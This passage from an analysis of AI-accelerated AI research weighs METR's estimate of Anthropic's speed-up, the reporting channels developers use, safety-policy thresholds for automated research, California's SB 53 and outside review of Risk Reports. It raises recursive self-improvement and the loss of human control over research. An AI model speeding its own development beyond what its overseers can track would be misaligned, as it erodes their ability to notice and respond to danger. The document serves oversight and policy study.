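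Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer. METR had published its assessment of Anthropic five days earlier. Anyone estimating such a speed-up from outside has the same difficulty separating AI's help from the effects of a new training method or a bigger model.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the remaining research would take four years at the old pace:

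- If progress is now twice as fast and stays that way, the research will take two years.
- If the pace doubles again after a year because better models speed up research further, it will take 18 months.
- If AI's help turns out to be negligible and other causes have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, it will take 40 months.

The AI Futures Project's dates make most sense if AI causes much of the speed-up and the effect grows as the models improve. A speed-up from late adoption of reinforcement learning would not compound in this way. If late adoption explained most of Anthropic's faster progress, the project would lose its main reason for moving the dates, but it would still have other reasons to expect rapid progress.

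### Delays between better tools and better models

A better agent can't immediately produce a better model. Suppose a developer's staff get a much stronger agent in April. They need a few weeks to change how they work, and the experiments they run with it produce useful results over the summer. The best ideas then go into a large training run, which usually takes three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. Reinforcement learning and safety tests follow. The first model to benefit fully from the agent may not appear until early the next year. Improvements to reinforcement learning can reach users sooner, because they don't require a new pretraining run.

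People who believe the effect is large can use this delay to explain DeepMind's steady trend. Its staff greatly increased their use of AI between April and September 2026, so most of the benefit would not have reached its models by October.

But the delay between better tools and better models also supports the sceptics' strongest argument, which is that progress at Anthropic and OpenAI sped up too early for AI agents to have caused it. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026. Agents were already writing much of the code by then, but if better tools take several months to produce better models, those agents could hardly have caused a change in October. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

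If something else caused the speed-up in 2025 and AI causes most of it now, then either the other cause faded just as AI's help grew, which would be a coincidence, or progress should have become even faster during 2026. A gradual increase would be hard to see, because there are so few models and METR's main estimate uses a single rate for the whole period since October 2025. The sceptics' argument therefore works well against the claim that agents started the speed-up, but less well against METR's narrower claim that agents now cause most of it.

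Models released in 2027 should provide better evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly been catching up on pretraining and reinforcement learning, their progress should return towards its old rate once those gains run out. If agents are the main cause, progress should stay fast or speed up, and DeepMind's index should start to rise more steeply. But deliberate pauses will make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 for security reasons, and in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about recursive self-improvement.

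## How the figures are reported and who can check them

Outsiders will have to judge the models of 2027 largely by what their developers publish. Developers describe their automation in interviews, research reports and safety documents, and the same figure deserves much more trust in some of these sources than in others.

### From podcasts to risk reports

A system card comes out with a new model and describes its abilities, test results and risks. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. Each one covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use, and discusses whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires a new Risk Report every three to six months.

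| Channel | How precisely developers define their terms | What a false statement would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and posts | Usually a round number with no counting rule | Some embarrassment, if anyone checks |
| Research reports | A date, a unit and part of the method | Criticism from researchers, and awkward comparisons with later reports |
| System cards | Named tests of a named model | A public correction, and doubt about the company's other safety claims |
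| Risk Reports | A written threshold and an argument about whether the models have crossed it | Contradiction by an outside reviewer, and possibly a fine |

Amodei never clearly withdrew his statement that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true", although he narrowed it moments later. Errors in system cards are easier to trace, though the developer still chooses most of the tests and writes the conclusions. Anthropic (2026) lists dated corrections of small errors in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. On 25 June it changed the summary's description of alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals nobody intended, from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. It also admitted that the card had described a change to one benchmark's grading that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. OpenAI (2026) keeps a similar list for GPT-6 Astra.

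A share prospectus would be held to a stricter standard than any of these. In the United States, investors can sue over an untrue statement of an important fact in the document a company files to sell its shares. Commentators expected Anthropic to list on the stock market. If its filing gave the percentage of its code written by AI and defined how that was measured, the figure would be more credible than the "90%-plus" that its finance chief gave on a podcast.

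### Greenblatt's case for formal documents

Greenblatt argued in the October 2025 post for Redwood Research that if Anthropic considers the AI-written share an important measure of automation, it should publish the number somewhere credible, such as a system card, and explain exactly what it counted. He said he believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". He puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even about simple numbers, especially when Amodei has a reason to want a particular answer.

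System cards had already begun to include this kind of information. Greenblatt cites the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, which had a section on a survey of staff who had used the model. He also points out that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate AI progress, even though its plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on people trusting what it says about AI.

Greenblatt worried that posts like his might discourage executives from making predictions. He asked for more forecasts covering the next three to 12 months, with clear criteria for deciding whether they came true. He preferred forecasts about which tasks AI can do alone, or how much it speeds up engineers, to forecasts about the share of code AI writes. He thought that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive. One of his reasons was that staff at an AI developer may use AI as much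 as possible to learn how it works and to test their own product, which raises the share even when it saves no time.

The 2026 reports provide about half of what he asked for. Anthropic's June report explains what the company counted, but it gives "more than 80%" rather than an exact number, and readers can't recalculate it. OpenAI defines "researcher" in a methods appendix to its September report and warns there that its measurements miss some use of agents. Google came closest in its choice of document, because its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon includes the share of pull requests that agents made alone.

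### What the safety policies measure

AI developers have policies for deciding when a model's abilities have become dangerous, and these policies cover the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons for concern about this automation. As AI does more of the research, people may understand and control less of it. Faster progress would also leave less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond.

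Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's models cross the policy's threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares Anthropic's threshold with the highest level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the levels Google DeepMind set in 2025. For all three companies, meeting either condition is enough.

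| Developer | Automation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers | Progress is at least twice as fast, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | An agent is a better research scientist than any person | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

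None of these thresholds uses the share of code written by AI. That is sensible, because a company could have AI write all its code and still develop models at the same pace as before.

The thresholds for acceleration are far apart. A company whose progress was 2.5 times as fast because of AI would have passed Anthropic's threshold but be only halfway to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's "substantially" leaves more to judgement. OpenAI also has a lower level, called High, for a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's "automated research intern" sounds a little more junior than that, but several copies working all night could be just as useful.

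Anthropic defines its own test in unusual detail. Progress has to be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The company also has to find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would speed up progress further.

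Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To make that much progress in one year while computing power still only triples, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers would have to find three years' worth of improvements in one year.

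The test is easier to meet on cause, because Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation caused the doubling, not prove it. Nostalgebraist argues that reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's faster progress, but that argument would keep the company below its threshold only if it made automation an implausible cause.

Crossing the line now has fewer automatic consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a model that crosses the line and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

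### How Anthropic judged its newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk from automated AI research as low. Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human researchers and the pace of progress to be in line with the existing trend.

The next card, published in November, covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and includes an outside opinion. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It also found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a computer can check. It based this mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

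METR did this work without pay and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text. But its observations date from 23 September, when it had seen much less of Anthropic's internal information than it used for its assessment of the company's research. METR published that assessment on 5 November, four days before the model came out, and refers readers of the card to the assessment for a fuller picture.

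METR's conclusion that full automation is unlikely addresses only half of Anthropic's test. The other half, whether progress has doubled, is a much closer call. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is too uncertain to say confidently whether the true figure is above or below two.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below two in the public version of its August Risk Report, but acknowledged in the private version that it could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". This criticism is fair because the published sentence, though it may well have been true, left out the uncertainty that mattered most for the threshold.

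METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, even though METR thought they might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, uses a heading to accuse the company of gaslighting its readers about this threat.

### What outsiders want to track

The Georgetown report came out of a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, propose three groups of indicators: measures of general ability, benchmarks for AI research tasks, and signs of automation inside the companies. The AI-written share is not among them. For the signs inside companies, the developers have since published at least some relevant data on every item:

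| Proposed indicator | Examples published in 2026 |
|---|---|
| How companies divide research spending | OpenAI's figures for the AI its researchers use each day |
| Research hiring and staffing | Anthropic's study of its own workforce |
| Size and difficulty of the tasks people delegate | OpenAI's success rates by length of task |
| Which tasks make up AI research | OpenAI's token counts for each phase of research |
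| Gap between internal and public models | The dates of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Pace of research progress | Google DeepMind's capability index and OpenAI's pretraining loss |
| Researchers' impressions | Surveys and interviews at Anthropic and OpenAI |

Toner and colleagues consider data on delegated tasks, the pace of progress and researchers' impressions especially valuable, and think the last two are also easy to collect. The entry for the gap between models is the weakest. METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before its release, but Anthropic's staff may have used it for longer.

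Some of their more specific suggestions would reveal much more than a count of code. One is to report the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. Another is to compare the computing power used for experiments that AI designed with that used for experiments that people designed. A company short of chips would not use many of them to test an agent's ideas unless it trusted the agent's judgement. A model that writes all the code for people's ideas would score zero on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

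The hardest parts of research also lack good benchmarks. Toner and colleagues rank research work in levels, from engineering and running experiments up to having ideas and setting a direction. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They suggest watching how quickly models progress through the lower levels, since evidence about the top may appear only shortly before AI can do everything.

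More data may not settle the argument, because the workshop's participants disagreed about how AI research works and could draw different forecasts from the same figures. If agents took over most experiments and progress didn't speed up, a sceptic would conclude that the bottleneck was lasting, while someone expecting explosive progress would think only one obstacle remained.

### Why developers might shade the figures

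Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, and reporting that AI writes a high share of their own code helps advertise those products. Toner and colleagues note that companies may also release information selectively to attract investment. Amodei has another reason to favour high numbers, because he predicted them.

Developers also have incentives to report lower figures. Reporting very fast automation may invite regulation. It may also force a developer to admit that its models have crossed one of its own thresholds, which can mean costly safeguards and more outside scrutiny. Competitors could also learn from a detailed account of how the company uses its agents.

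Incentives also vary by document, since a company gains most from a high number in an interview and from a low one in a risk assessment. This does not show that anyone adjusted a figure, and the share of code written by AI is a different quantity from the pace of progress. But an unexpectedly low share in an advertisement, or an unexpectedly high speed-up in a safety report, is stronger evidence than a figure that serves the company's interest.

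### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are not public.

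The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A false claim in a Risk Report could break this rule, but overstating the share of AI-written code on a podcast probably would not, because that isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic reportedly trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer. The law also counts reinforcement learning and other later training, which may put some of these models above the threshold. But a developer that finds more efficient methods could train very capable models that the law does not cover, and automation would contribute to this if agents find those methods.

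Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with its AI Act. Toner and colleagues wrote in January that neither this code nor SB 53 did much to reveal how far companies had automated their research. They also warned that the AI Act may not apply to models a company uses internally outside the EU, where Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their research.

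OpenAI wants the law to go further, and says in its September report that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It promised to keep publishing even without such a law, and released another report in November. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

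A badly designed reporting duty could make things worse. Some workshop participants with government experience said AI companies were quite willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict rules could put lawyers in charge of what companies share, and could keep requiring today's indicators after they have stopped being useful. They suggest that companies might give detailed data to the government and a more general account to the public.

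### Who has seen the data

METR has examined more of Anthropic's evidence than any other outside body that has published its findings. In its first review of a Risk Report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey the report relied on was too small and its questions too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. Much of the other evidence was internal, and METR had seen only some of it.

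METR had much better access for its autumn assessment, although Lorica notes that it still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment's main findings are about the pace of progress, so they are not an audit of the share of code written by AI.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions also prevent other researchers from checking METR's reasoning. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have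 reached a different estimate from the same data.

Under Anthropic's rules for such reviews, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they need the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors. They must keep company secrets but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic. A full review is compulsory only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so the company can avoid a compulsory review by concluding that progress has not quite doubled. The Trust can prevent this by requesting a review, which it can do at any time.

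Anthropic's employees are the people best placed to notice if the public version of a Risk Report is misleading. The company's policy gives at least 200 of them the unredacted reports and lets staff report violations anonymously. It also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.
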